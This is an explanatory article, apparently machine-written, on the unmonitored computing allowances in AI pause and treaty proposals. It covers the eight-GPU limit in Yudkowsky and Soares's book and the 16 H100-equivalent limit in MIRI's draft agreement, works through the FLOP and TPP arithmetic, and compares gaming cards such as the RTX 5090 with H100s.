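# Unmonitored computing limits in AI pause and treaty proposals, and how they compare with gaming PCs

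## What an unmonitored computing allowance is and how it is measured

An AI pause is an enforced halt to, or cap on, training more capable general-purpose AI. Its advocates mostly want it to last years or decades. No government has adopted one, but several groups have drafted rules that work largely by controlling computer chips. The unmonitored allowance is the amount of computing power these drafts usually let people keep without registering it, licensing it or opening it to inspectors. It is eight data-center chips in one proposal and about a thousand in another.

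The size of the allowance matters to ordinary computer owners because AI chips are closely related to the graphics cards in gaming PCs. NVIDIA, which designs most of the world's AI chips, also sells gaming cards, and both product lines contain Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply and add large grids of numbers. These operations make up almost all the work in a neural network, as NVIDIA explains on its engineering blog. A rule against unmonitored data centers therefore also limits, intentionally or not, how many gaming PCs one person may own.

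### Why the proposals count chips

One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty limits computing power, which inspectors can measure before training, as a proxy for what an AI system can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and waiting until afterwards may be too late.

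It is a workable proxy because training frontier models, the most capable at a given time, takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. The supply chain is also narrow. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates most of NVIDIA's AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, contrasts this with software, which MIRI considers much harder to monitor and regulate than nuclear weapons.

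Researchers are another possible target. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and their draft restricts research too. But chips are easier to track, because a training method fits in a file or in someone's memory, while a single data-center chip can draw 700 watts and leaves a sales record. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to stay unaccounted for even after further tracing.

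### Total operations and speed

The proposals contain two kinds of limit, and the similar names of their units make them easy to confuse.

A training-compute threshold limits the total arithmetic used to train one model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. For comparison, they estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

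An unmonitored computing allowance is a hardware limit. It caps how fast a person's machines can calculate, whatever the owner does with them, and is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four set numerical thresholds. All four cap total operations (FLOP), and three also cap speed.

The reason to have both is that total FLOP is hard to see. It describes an event, and an inspector must either watch the event or reconstruct it later. Chips stay in a room. If the unmonitored chips are slow enough, nobody can finish a forbidden run on them in a reasonable time, and the inspector can ignore them. The arithmetic is one line:

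time = total FLOP ÷ (peak speed × share of peak speed actually achieved)

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent of peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. On those assumptions, a thousand H100s, the NVIDIA data-center chip that several proposals use as a yardstick, would take about 12 days to reach the forbidden 10^24 FLOP. A single H100 would take 32 years, and one top gaming card about 150 years. The gaming card would take a year and a half to reach even 10^22 FLOP, the level that would trigger monitoring. Sixteen H100s, the allowance in the MIRI draft, would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which Scher and colleagues describe as "somewhat impractical".

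Whether two years of training is long enough to deter violators depends on how fast other developers are advancing. Today, a model trained for two years on a small cluster would be badly out of date by the time it was finished, so the run would be pointless. Under a pause, the frontier stands still, at least officially, and a patient violator loses much less by waiting. A hardware limit therefore gives weaker protection during a pause lasting decades than it would today, unless its drafters leave a wide margin between the allowance and what a forbidden training run would require.

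### The H100 and Total Processing Performance

One H100-equivalent is any quantity of hardware with a combined speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the figure Scher and colleagues use for NVIDIA's H100, a chip released in 2022. The chip's specification sheet lists several speeds, so the size of the unit depends on which one is used. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the SXM version in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip part of the arithmetic when enough of the numbers are zero. According to a footnote in an H100 datasheet from NVIDIA (2024), the speed without sparsity is half that, or about 989 trillion FLOP/s.

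They also define the unit in a second way, through Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second, again without sparsity. The formula multiplies it by 2 because each step is two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The result is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it multiplies. For the H100, that is 989 × 16, or 15,824.

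TPP multiplies speed by bit length because chips run faster on shorter numbers, and a maker could otherwise make any chip look twice as powerful by quoting its speed in a shorter format. On the H100, halving the bit length doubles the speed. Its 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits give a TPP of 15,832, the same as its 16-bit score up to rounding. Scher and colleagues close a similar loophole in the training-compute threshold. They count FLOP both as 16-bit equivalents and as raw operations in whatever format the developer used, and take the higher count.

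US export-control law also uses TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers those controls, measured permitted chip shipments in TPP in the February 2025 text of *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*.

Scher and colleagues count the speed of any hardware that someone could configure to train or run AI. They do not use a list of named AI chips that leaves out gaming cards, because they see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, by contrast, exclude consumer graphics cards from their analysis and leave open whether such cards could produce a violation.

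### Converting a gaming card

The card to convert is the GeForce RTX 5090, which was still NVIDIA's flagship for gamers in October 2026. That month, *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?* (Lilly, 2026) reported that NVIDIA was shipping the card despite tight supply.

NVIDIA's paper on the RTX 50 series architecture lists two 16-bit speeds without sparsity for the RTX 5090, 209.5 and 419 trillion FLOP/s. The card's Tensor Cores multiply pairs of numbers and add up the products. The lower speed applies when they keep the sum in 32 bits, which is more accurate, and the higher speed when they keep it in 16. NVIDIA introduced the 32-bit sum for training, so 209.5 trillion is the fairer figure to compare with an H100. By that figure, an RTX 5090 equals 0.21 H100-equivalents.

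Now take the same card in FP4, a 4-bit format, with the same 32-bit running total. NVIDIA gives 1,676 trillion operations per second. Multiply by 4 bits and the TPP is 6,704, or 0.42 of an H100. The shorter format should have left the score unchanged, as it does on the H100. But the RTX 5090 runs eight times faster at 4 bits than at 16, where TPP corrects only for a factor of four. The choice of number format alone has doubled the answer. (So does keeping the 16-bit format and switching to the less accurate sum: 419 × 16 is also 6,704.)

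The same calculation for the other cards that NVIDIA describes in that paper gives the following.

| Chip | 16-bit training speed (trillion FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents by that speed | Highest TPP | H100-equivalents by highest TPP | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 989 | 1 | 15,824 | 1 | 80 GB |
| RTX 5090 | 209.5 | 0.21 | 6,704 | 0.42 | 32 GB |
| RTX 5080 | 112.6 | 0.11 | 3,602 | 0.23 | 16 GB |
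| RTX 5070 Ti | 87.9 | 0.09 | 2,812 | 0.18 | 16 GB |
| RTX 5070 | 61.7 | 0.06 | 1,976 | 0.12 | 12 GB |

NVIDIA advertises a different figure from any of these to buyers. Its product page, *GeForce RTX 5090*, lists "3352 AI TOPS", or trillions of AI operations per second. This is the card's 4-bit speed with sparsity, which is 16 times its 16-bit training speed. An owner who divided this figure by the H100's 989 would conclude that one gaming card equals more than three H100s, which is eight or sixteen times too high, depending on the method. A law that ordinary people have to apply to their own computers would need to specify which figure to use.

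MIRI's *Summary* gives a rule of thumb that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of "most consumer PC hardware". This fits the gaming cards in the table fairly well by highest TPP, where the ratio runs from 2.4 for the RTX 5090 to 8 for the RTX 5070. By 16-bit training speed, the ratio runs from 4.7 to 16, so the rule overstates the capacity of the cheaper cards. The rule is about right for enthusiast PCs, but most household computers contain nothing as fast as an RTX 5070, so it makes them look much closer to an H100 than they are.

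Speed also leaves out some things that matter for training. Accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to the chip, limits how large a model the chip can hold. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB, 40% of the H100's 80 GB. If each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model) takes 16 bits, or two bytes, 32 GB can hold at most 16 billion of them. Training needs several times that space because the software stores other values for each parameter. The RTX 5090 reads its memory at 1.8 terabytes per second, a little over half the H100's 3.35.

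Connections between chips differ more. H100s in a server exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink at 900 gigabytes per second. The RTX 5090 uses PCI Express Gen 5, the ordinary slot inside a PC, which NVIDIA rates at 128 gigabytes per second on the H100. Chips training one model together must keep exchanging results, so five RTX 5090s would usually be worse for training than one H100, even though together they match its 16-bit speed. Scher and colleagues accept this kind of imprecision. They acknowledge that memory matters in training but judge that it matters less than the number of operations per second. Counting speed alone overstates what a group of gaming cards can do, so the error makes a safety limit more cautious.

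### Two pressures on a fixed allowance

An allowance fixed in H100-equivalents covers fewer consumer machines as those machines get faster. Better training methods can also reduce the total FLOP that a dangerous model requires, so an amount of hardware that was harmless when the drafters chose it may not stay harmless. Koopmanschap and Barten name both trends, and add that training methods that tolerate slow connections would let violators spread a training run across consumer cards and scattered sites. That would remove part of gaming hardware's current disadvantage.

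Rearranging the earlier formula shows how the two combine. The number of cards that an authority can safely leave unwatched is roughly

N = D ÷ (s × u × T)

where D is the total FLOP needed to train something dangerous, s the peak speed of one card, u the share of that speed a real run achieves, and T the longest time a violator would keep going. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the danger begins at 10^24 FLOP and that nobody would persist for more than a year. With the RTX 5090 at 8-bit speed and half of peak, N comes to about 150 cards. Double the speed of the card and it falls to about 75. Halve D as well and it falls to about 38. Nothing in the formula favors one cause over the other, but they call for opposite responses. Faster cards give an authority a reason to raise the limit in H100-equivalents, so that people who buy an ordinary new computer stay within the law. Cheaper training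 gives it a reason to lower the limit, and on the historical trend that Scher and colleagues use, a threefold drop each year in the FLOP needed for a given capability, it would have to do so often.

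## The limit of eight GPUs in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The strictest limit, eight GPUs, comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a popular book published in September 2025 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. They argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they want a worldwide ban on developing it. Governments would monitor large collections of AI chips, so they would need to decide how large a collection can be without being monitored.

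Yudkowsky and Soares think the "safest bet" is a low threshold, for example eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a type of chip used in both gaming cards and most AI servers.) fil-ter's review, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the book's passage, under which it would be illegal to keep nine such GPUs in your garage unmonitored. *More Was Possible*, Collier's critical review in Asterisk magazine, also describes the limit as applying to GPUs held without international monitoring. People could therefore legally own more than eight if they allowed monitoring.

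### How firm the number is

Yudkowsky and Soares do not derive the figure of eight. The book's online supplement gives the limit as "(say) eight unmonitored H100 GPUs from 2024", in an entry headed *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*. The H100 came out in 2022, so it may not be quite the same chip as "the most advanced" of 2024. A common NVIDIA server holds eight H100s, which would make eight a convenient limit, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not give that as a reason.

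The supplement also contains *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. A footnote describes 16 as twice the "clearly-safe limit" in the book, and the introduction says that many of the draft's numbers are best guesses that need further study. The authors therefore believe that eight is well below the danger level, but they do not claim that a ninth chip would be dangerous.

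Using the formula from the previous section and the assumptions of Scher and colleagues (8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed), eight H100s would need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level above which MIRI would prohibit training. They would need about 12 years to match the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Collier points out that developers of frontier models use tens of thousands of GPUs.

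The margin is smaller for someone who starts from an existing model. The draft treaty in the supplement has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. Eight H100s could pass that ceiling in under five months, and could pass 10^22 FLOP, where a developer would have to start reporting training runs, in about two weeks. An owner of eight unmonitored H100s could therefore break the supplement's rules fairly quickly, so "clearly safe" has to mean that such a violation would not lead to superintelligence.

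### The argument from unequal errors

Yudkowsky and Soares do not derive the limit. They argue that nobody should try to find the exact point at which a data center becomes risky. In the supplement, they write that a limit set too low will make it harder for a few people to make progress on interesting projects, while one set too high will lead to everyone's death. They consider the harm to those projects a real loss and say that proposing such a law brings them no joy. But they think the loss is small, partly because few people could afford to break the limit, since nine H100s would cost at least $270,000.

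I​t helps to write the argument out. Let p(L) be the yearly chance that someone with L unmonitored chips causes a catastrophe, C(L) the yearly cost to the world of enforcing that limit, and V the value of what a catastrophe would destroy. Lowering the limit from M chips to L is worthwhile if

V × (p(M) − p(L)) > C(L) − C(M)

Suppose that V is $10 million for each of eight billion people, or $80 quadrillion, and that lowering the limit from 16 chips to eight costs the world $1 billion a year in administration and lost research. The stricter limit pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of extinction by at least one in 80 million. Nobody can measure a probability that small, and people who think Yudkowsky and Soares are far too pessimistic could still accept that the reduction might be larger, so the argument is strong even without their near-certainty of doom.

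The argument also supports limits lower than the book's eight GPUs. The same reasoning favors four chips over eight, one over four, and none over one, as long as each cut removes a little risk. Suppose that banning laptops would cost $10 trillion a year. With the same V, the ban would still be worth it if it lowered the yearly risk by one in 8,000. Someone who accepts the argument but wants a limit above zero must also assume either that the risk is already negligible at that limit or that the cost of going lower rises very steeply. Calling eight "clearly safe" is an assumption of the first kind. It is a judgment about what eight chips can do, and the fact that one error is worse than the other doesn't support it.

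Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect the judgment to stay true. They write that the need for enormous computing power "won't last forever", because people could study existing language models, learn something about how intelligence works, and invent algorithms efficient enough to escape monitoring. They pair the limit on chips with a ban on research. If the research ban fails, eight chips will eventually be too many, and the argument from unequal errors then implies that the authorities should cut the limit again.

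Hardware equal to nine H100s could also become affordable for many hobbyists within ten years. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 blog post defending a different plan, gives the price of an H100 as $40,000, which would make nine of them even more expensive. But it also says the price of a given amount of chip speed falls 30 percent a year. At that rate, the hardware would go from $270,000 to about $45,000 in five years and under $8,000 in ten. The draft treaty would restrict research on faster AI chips, so the price would probably fall more slowly if the ban worked.

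A very low limit might also make a treaty less likely, which probably matters more than the burden on hobbyists. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that without a ban humanity will almost certainly die. On that view, setting the limit too low could be fatal too, because if its strictness lowered the chance of adoption by even one percentage point, humanity's chance of survival would fall by almost as much. The stricter limit is likely to raise that chance by far less if eight and, say, 50 chips are both safe.

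It is hard to say how large this effect would be. Almost no private person owns nine H100s, so few voters would lose anything directly. Governments could also start with a low limit and raise it later, which is easier than taking chips away from people who bought them legally. The political risk comes mostly from people who mistakenly believe the limit applies to their own computers, as some did soon after the book came out.

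### The falling ceiling of 2023

Yudkowsky had proposed a limit on computing power two years earlier, without giving a number. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In the TIME article *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) replied that this was far too little. The trade publication DatacenterDynamics reported in *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike* that he wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs and the closure of all large GPU clusters. Governments would cap the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI system, and lower the cap over the following years as training algorithms became more efficient.

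This threshold applies to training compute, whereas the eight-GPU limit applies to hardware held. More efficient training is a reason to lower both. The supplement's entry on chip ownership acknowledges the problem of better algorithms but has no schedule for lowering the eight-GPU limit. The draft treaty leaves later changes to an international agency.

### Eight GPUs and eight gaming cards

A public argument about the limit began when William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, reviewed the book on X. He did not mention the limit, but he quoted the book's demand that governments make it illegal for AI companies to "charge ahead" as they have been doing. He thought such a ban was extremely unlikely and possibly harmful, since stopping the leaders would give laggards time to catch up. He also saw the proposal as a distraction from more concrete technical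 and governance work.

Rob Bensinger, a MIRI employee, took this as a rejection of nearly all government restrictions, including compute monitoring, and set out that reading at length in *A Reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, suggested that MacAskill had meant a narrower claim, that a global ban relying on crude tools, "like banning anyone from having more than 8 GPUs", was unlikely to happen and could easily backfire.

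One commenter called this description of the limit a straw man. The book's figure refers to the most advanced GPUs of 2024 and marks the point at which international monitoring would begin. The complaint was fair, but it applied to Habryka's paraphrase, not to MacAskill's review. The commenter also understated the limit by describing it as the point where the world "starts caring" what the owner does. Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to hold more than eight of these GPUs without monitoring.

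MacAskill later replied under Bensinger's post that he had worded the sentence on compute governance poorly. He said he "definitely" disagreed with the view that government compute monitoring is a bad idea, and that he was glad for society to have more options. He still disagreed with the claim that only a global moratorium could make a meaningful difference to the risk.

The shortened phrase "8 GPUs" is misleading because most people who own a GPU own a gaming card. Eight RTX 5090s equal only 1.7 H100s by 16-bit training speed, or 3.4 by their highest TPP. Matching eight H100s would take about 38 RTX 5090s by training speed, or 19 by TPP. An ordinary gaming PC, with one card, is far below the limit.

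In a passage quoted in the same discussion, the supplement compared the H100 with "standard computers (consumer CPUs)" and described it as tens to thousands of times better at AI work. A CPU is a computer's general-purpose processor and is much slower at AI than a graphics card. A commenter objected that the H100 should be compared with consumer GPUs, because the prohibition would affect their owners first, and doubted that it was thousands of times better than those. The specifications support that doubt, since the H100 has about five times the 16-bit training speed of an RTX 5090 and nine times that of an RTX 5080.

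(Another commenter erred in the opposite direction, giving both the H100 and the RTX 5080 about 50 trillion FLOP/s and putting the difference down to memory. That leaves out the circuits that make the H100 so much faster on short numbers, as the commenter then acknowledged.)

Someone who had helped write the passage replied to the objection, agreeing that top gaming cards were within a factor of ten of an H100 but defending the comparison with ordinary computers as a way to judge how burdensome the treaty would be. Having to ban the best consumer GPUs would be "not so bad", whereas banning laptops would be very burdensome or impossible. The contributor guessed that an H100 was 3 to 300 times better than most consumer laptops at AI tasks, and knew of no good published work on the question. The contributor also accepted another reader's point that most of a laptop's computing power is in its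 GPU, so a comparison with laptop CPUs could not show how the policy would affect laptops.

This answer contains the second kind of premise that the argument from unequal errors needs, a point below which the burden of a stricter limit rises steeply. The contributor guesses that eight H100s equal between 24 and 2,400 laptops. Even at the low end, the authorities could cut the limit to a twentieth of its size before it affected a typical laptop. Gaming PCs would be affected sooner, since an RTX 5090 would already exceed a limit of one-fifth of an H100, measured by 16-bit training speed.

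Yudkowsky may be more lenient toward gamers than the contributor. He discussed tracking GPUs on Ezra Klein's podcast, and one listener later recalled him saying that people would be allowed to keep their normal gaming GPUs, but added "if I remember correctly". The listener doubted that this would be safe for long, because the human brain runs on about 20 watts and a much more efficient kind of AI might one day train on a single gaming card.

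Even with present methods, exempting gaming cards would have different results from limiting total computing speed. Forty RTX 5090s have more 16-bit training speed than eight H100s, so a limit set at the total speed of eight H100s would restrict their owner, while a blanket exemption for gaming hardware would not. The book's wording, which counts only GPUs as powerful as the best of 2024, does not settle which rule should apply.

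## The limit of 16 H100-equivalents in MIRI's draft agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows twice as much unmonitored hardware as the book and includes a calculation to support its limit. Any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s is a covered chip cluster. Its owner must keep it in a facility that the government has declared to the other parties and that inspectors can visit. Anyone can keep a smaller set in an office or basement without registering it.

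MIRI published the draft on November 18, 2025, along with a post about its training limits. The treaty in the book's supplement already had the limit of 16, but it gave enforcement to a highly centralized international authority. In the newer draft, an international office called the Coalition Technical Body coordinates enforcement, while the United States and China do most of the checking with their own intelligence services. One of the drafters called the name change from "treaty" to "agreement" mostly rhetorical.

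### The training limits

The hardware limit backs up the training limits of 10^24 FLOP for a new model and 10^23 FLOP for post-training. Above the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP, a developer must submit the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP in advance, and give officials supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site then check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, and give or refuse written permission. The Technical Body can pause the run later if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP.

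These limits were well below the frontier when the drafters chose them. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the post that accompanied the draft, puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run at around a million dollars. It names DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24, as examples of 2025 models above the limit. The drafters thought that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

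People could keep using all of those models. Developers have published the weights (the model's parameters) of many of them for anyone to download, so no government could stop people from running them. The drafters think it is still feasible to stop people from changing them much, so post-training has its own, lower limit.

That limit would still allow a lot of further training, even of a large model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in the autumn of 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, according to 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so 10^23 FLOP would be enough to train the model further on about 160 billion tokens, or the text of around a million books. It would cover less reinforcement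 learning, because generating the model's attempts also takes computing power.

Large-scale post-training can make a good model noticeably better. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by applying large-scale reinforcement learning to its earlier Kimi K3 and changing some of the architecture. Kimi K3 scored 0.9 percent above the average model on Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions, and K3.1 Pro scored 5.1 percent above.

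### Two years on 16 chips

On the drafters' usual assumptions, 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second. Dividing the reporting threshold by that speed gives

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

The post-training limit is ten times higher, so the same chips reach it in 73 days. They need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

The choice of 8-bit arithmetic is cautious for an H100, since the run would take four years at 16 bits. It is less cautious for newer chips, which the draft measures by TPP. A cluster with the same TPP, running at full efficiency in a 4-bit format, would perform twice as many operations per second as at 8 bits and reach 10^24 operations in one year. Whether that matters depends on how well developers can train models at 4 bits.

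The drafters made the same calculation for other cluster sizes and listed each result with the date by which they expect governments to have registered clusters of that size. The table adds the post-training limit.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
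| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | Never |

The last two columns nearly match. If someone started a forbidden run on the day the agreement took effect, the authorities would find the cluster, whatever its size, at about the time the run finished. This tight schedule conflicts with the text of the agreement, which gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster. Under the drafters' timetable, governments would find the smallest clusters more than a year after that deadline.

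The table also shows that a limit of 16 effectively protects only the highest training limit. The owner of 16 unmonitored H100s would pass the reporting threshold after a week and the post-training limit in under three months, which is not an unusual length for a training run. To make violators need two years in those cases as well, governments would have to lower the hardware limit to 1.6 H100-equivalents for the post-training limit and 0.16 for the reporting threshold. A single RTX 5090 exceeds 0.16 when measured by 16-bit training speed. A hardware limit that allows gaming PCs therefore cannot enforce the reporting threshold, so the agreement has to rely on reports from owners or other people.

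### Who would be over the limit

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, and very few individuals own that many. They say nobody would exceed the limit by accident because they had a few old game consoles.

Academics and small companies are closest to the limit. MIRI compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. A lab with two eight-H100 servers would be exactly at the limit, which is legal because the definition covers only sets above 16. A third server in the same building would put the lab over the limit, and the draft uses three servers as one of its examples of a covered cluster. A single NVL72, a rack-sized NVIDIA server with 72 newer chips, would also exceed the limit.

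A lab that went over the limit would still own its chips but might have to move them to a larger, monitored data center. It could then use them over a network, as cloud customers already do. Governments might also offer to buy the chips or subsidize the electricity. The lab would need approval to move its chips again, and a broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction. These rules would be a nuisance, but a much smaller one than confiscation. Since the lab could keep using its chips, the complaint that a low limit would stop useful research is weaker. The restrictions on training would hold back far more research than the rule on where chips are kept.

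The drafters' remaining reason, ease of enforcement, favors a higher limit. They expect a data center with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce, but MIRI concedes that even a cluster of that size "probably isn't reliably monitorable". A limit chosen only for ease of enforcement would be in the hundreds at least. The drafters accepted a limit they expect to enforce imperfectly because they thought a higher one would be too dangerous.

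### The memory limit and the largest open models

Under the current text, a set of chips is also a covered cluster if it has more accelerator memory than 16 H100s, or 1,280 GB (16 × 80 GB). This addition addresses the concern that someone could use many small clusters together. An appendix on finding chips still defines a covered cluster by computing power alone, which is inconsistent with the new definition.

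An owner has to stay under both limits, so the memory limit reduces the number of chips allowed when a chip has more memory relative to its speed than the H100 does. For example, eight chips as fast as an H100 but with twice the memory would use up the whole allowance.

Memory also determines which existing models someone can run at home or in a lab. Running them is legal, even if their training took far more than 10^24 FLOP. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, needs about 1 TB if each parameter takes 8 bits, which fits within the limit.

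The largest open models no longer fit in the 1,280 GB of memory on 16 H100s. In July 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, described it as the world's largest open-weight model, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the size of the files as 1.56 TB. K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters and needs about 1.4 TB even at 4 bits per parameter. Compressing the parameters to just under 3.7 bits each would fill the 1,280 GB and leave no memory for the model to work with. The owner could keep part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory, which the draft agreement does not count, but the model would run much more slowly. Most people who wanted to use such a model would go to a company that runs it in a monitored data center.

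The memory test now makes it harder to run the strongest open models on unmonitored hardware, an effect the drafters do not mention among their reasons for the limit. Training those models further is harder still, because training a model takes more memory than running it.

MIRI's drafters focused on training because in August 2025 they thought it was not obvious that running existing models could do much to bring about superintelligence. They acknowledge that if a model could automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control its use, which would require more invasive measures. Open models have improved a good deal since then. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well AI agents carry out tasks through a command line. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 58.2, in the comparison that 问舟 reproduces. One benchmark is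 not enough to determine whether running such a model without oversight is dangerous, but the 2025 judgment was about weaker models, and somebody should reassess it before governments adopt the draft.

### Whether 16 is too low

The main objection to the limit came from a commenter on the draft, who thought it "a bit too low". The commenter argued that governments could safely allow training runs smaller than the largest at the time, since those had not caused a catastrophe. The largest runs used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and 16 H100s running at half their 16-bit speed would need 1,981 years to repeat one.

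The commenter then proposed a different limit, which follows from the formula N = D ÷ (s × u × T) in the first section. If better methods cut the computation needed for frontier training tenfold, to D = 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and governments want violators to need 50 years to complete a training run, then N is about 64 chips. This assumes that each H100 runs at half its peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s.

One of the drafters replied that 8-bit speed would be a better basis, which cuts the answer to 32, and attributed most of the remaining disagreement to the gap between 10^24 FLOP and 5 × 10^26. That is right, and the gap matters even more than it appears from the two answers, because the commenter was far more cautious than the drafters about time. If violators needed only two years, as in the draft, the commenter's other assumptions would allow 800 H100s at 8-bit speed. That is 50 times the draft's limit,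 and all of the difference comes from where each side thinks the danger might begin.

MIRI does not claim to know where that is. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the computing power used in training and how well a model predicts text. Companies use them to forecast a large model's performance from small experiments. But these forecasts are of prediction error, which nobody can reliably translate into the ability to do AI research or build a weapon. They also assume fixed algorithms and data, and both are improving quickly. If a pause stopped those improvements, forecasts might become good enough to set a better limit. Until then, MIRI describes adopting a limit of 10^24 FLOP as a gamble that nobody can train a superintelligence below that level with the methods that exist when the agreement starts, or below 10^22 FLOP with methods that researchers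 develop illegally afterwards.

MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver should brake. The comparison supports a low limit but gives no reason to choose 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25.

MIRI imagines the agreement taking effect one or two years after the draft. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would by then produce what took 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025. That is about the level of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, and less than a fiftieth of the computing power used in the largest runs of 2025. The limit would therefore still be strict when adopted, though less so than when the draft was published.

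The commenter also allows for only a tenfold improvement in methods over 50 years. At the historical rate, that improvement takes about two years, so the allowance would be enough only if a ban on AI research slowed progress greatly. If methods improved 20-fold instead, the commenter's own formula would give 16 chips at 8-bit speed, which would support MIRI's number.

In two years, 16 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP and 64 can perform 4 × 10^24. If violators persist for about that long, the stricter limit makes a difference only if dangerous training becomes possible between those two amounts, because both limits are safe if it takes more and neither is safe if it takes less. Suppose someone knows only that the danger will begin somewhere between 10^20 and 10^28 FLOP at some point during the pause, and considers every order of magnitude equally likely. The chance that it falls in the gap is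 then about 7.5 percent. Somebody would still have to attempt the run and succeed, but this probability is large compared with the inconvenience of making labs with 17 to 64 chips move them to a data center. On this narrow question, MIRI has the stronger argument. A higher limit would have to be much easier to enforce to be worth the risk, and 64 is in the same difficult range as 16.

Another commenter thought it possible that 10^20 FLOP would be enough to build a superintelligence. One H100 could do that much computation in a little over a day, so no limit on clusters would help. The commenter argued that nobody could enforce a rule against this, and that governments should plan on the assumption that they won't have to. The closest MIRI comes to an answer is its ban on research, which is meant to prevent anyone from discovering such a method.

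A third commenter worried about politics. The European Union's AI Act treats models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as a possible systemic risk, and California's SB 53 defines frontier models as those above 10^26. A ban at 10^24 would prohibit some training runs that are too small to fall under the strictest rules of either law. The commenter suspected that legislators had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility, and one of the drafters agreed that MIRI could add a safety analysis. But the difference will probably make it harder to win support for the draft, because developers can comply with the existing laws by publishing documents and reporting incidents, while MIRI's limit would stop them from training.

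### Changing the limit

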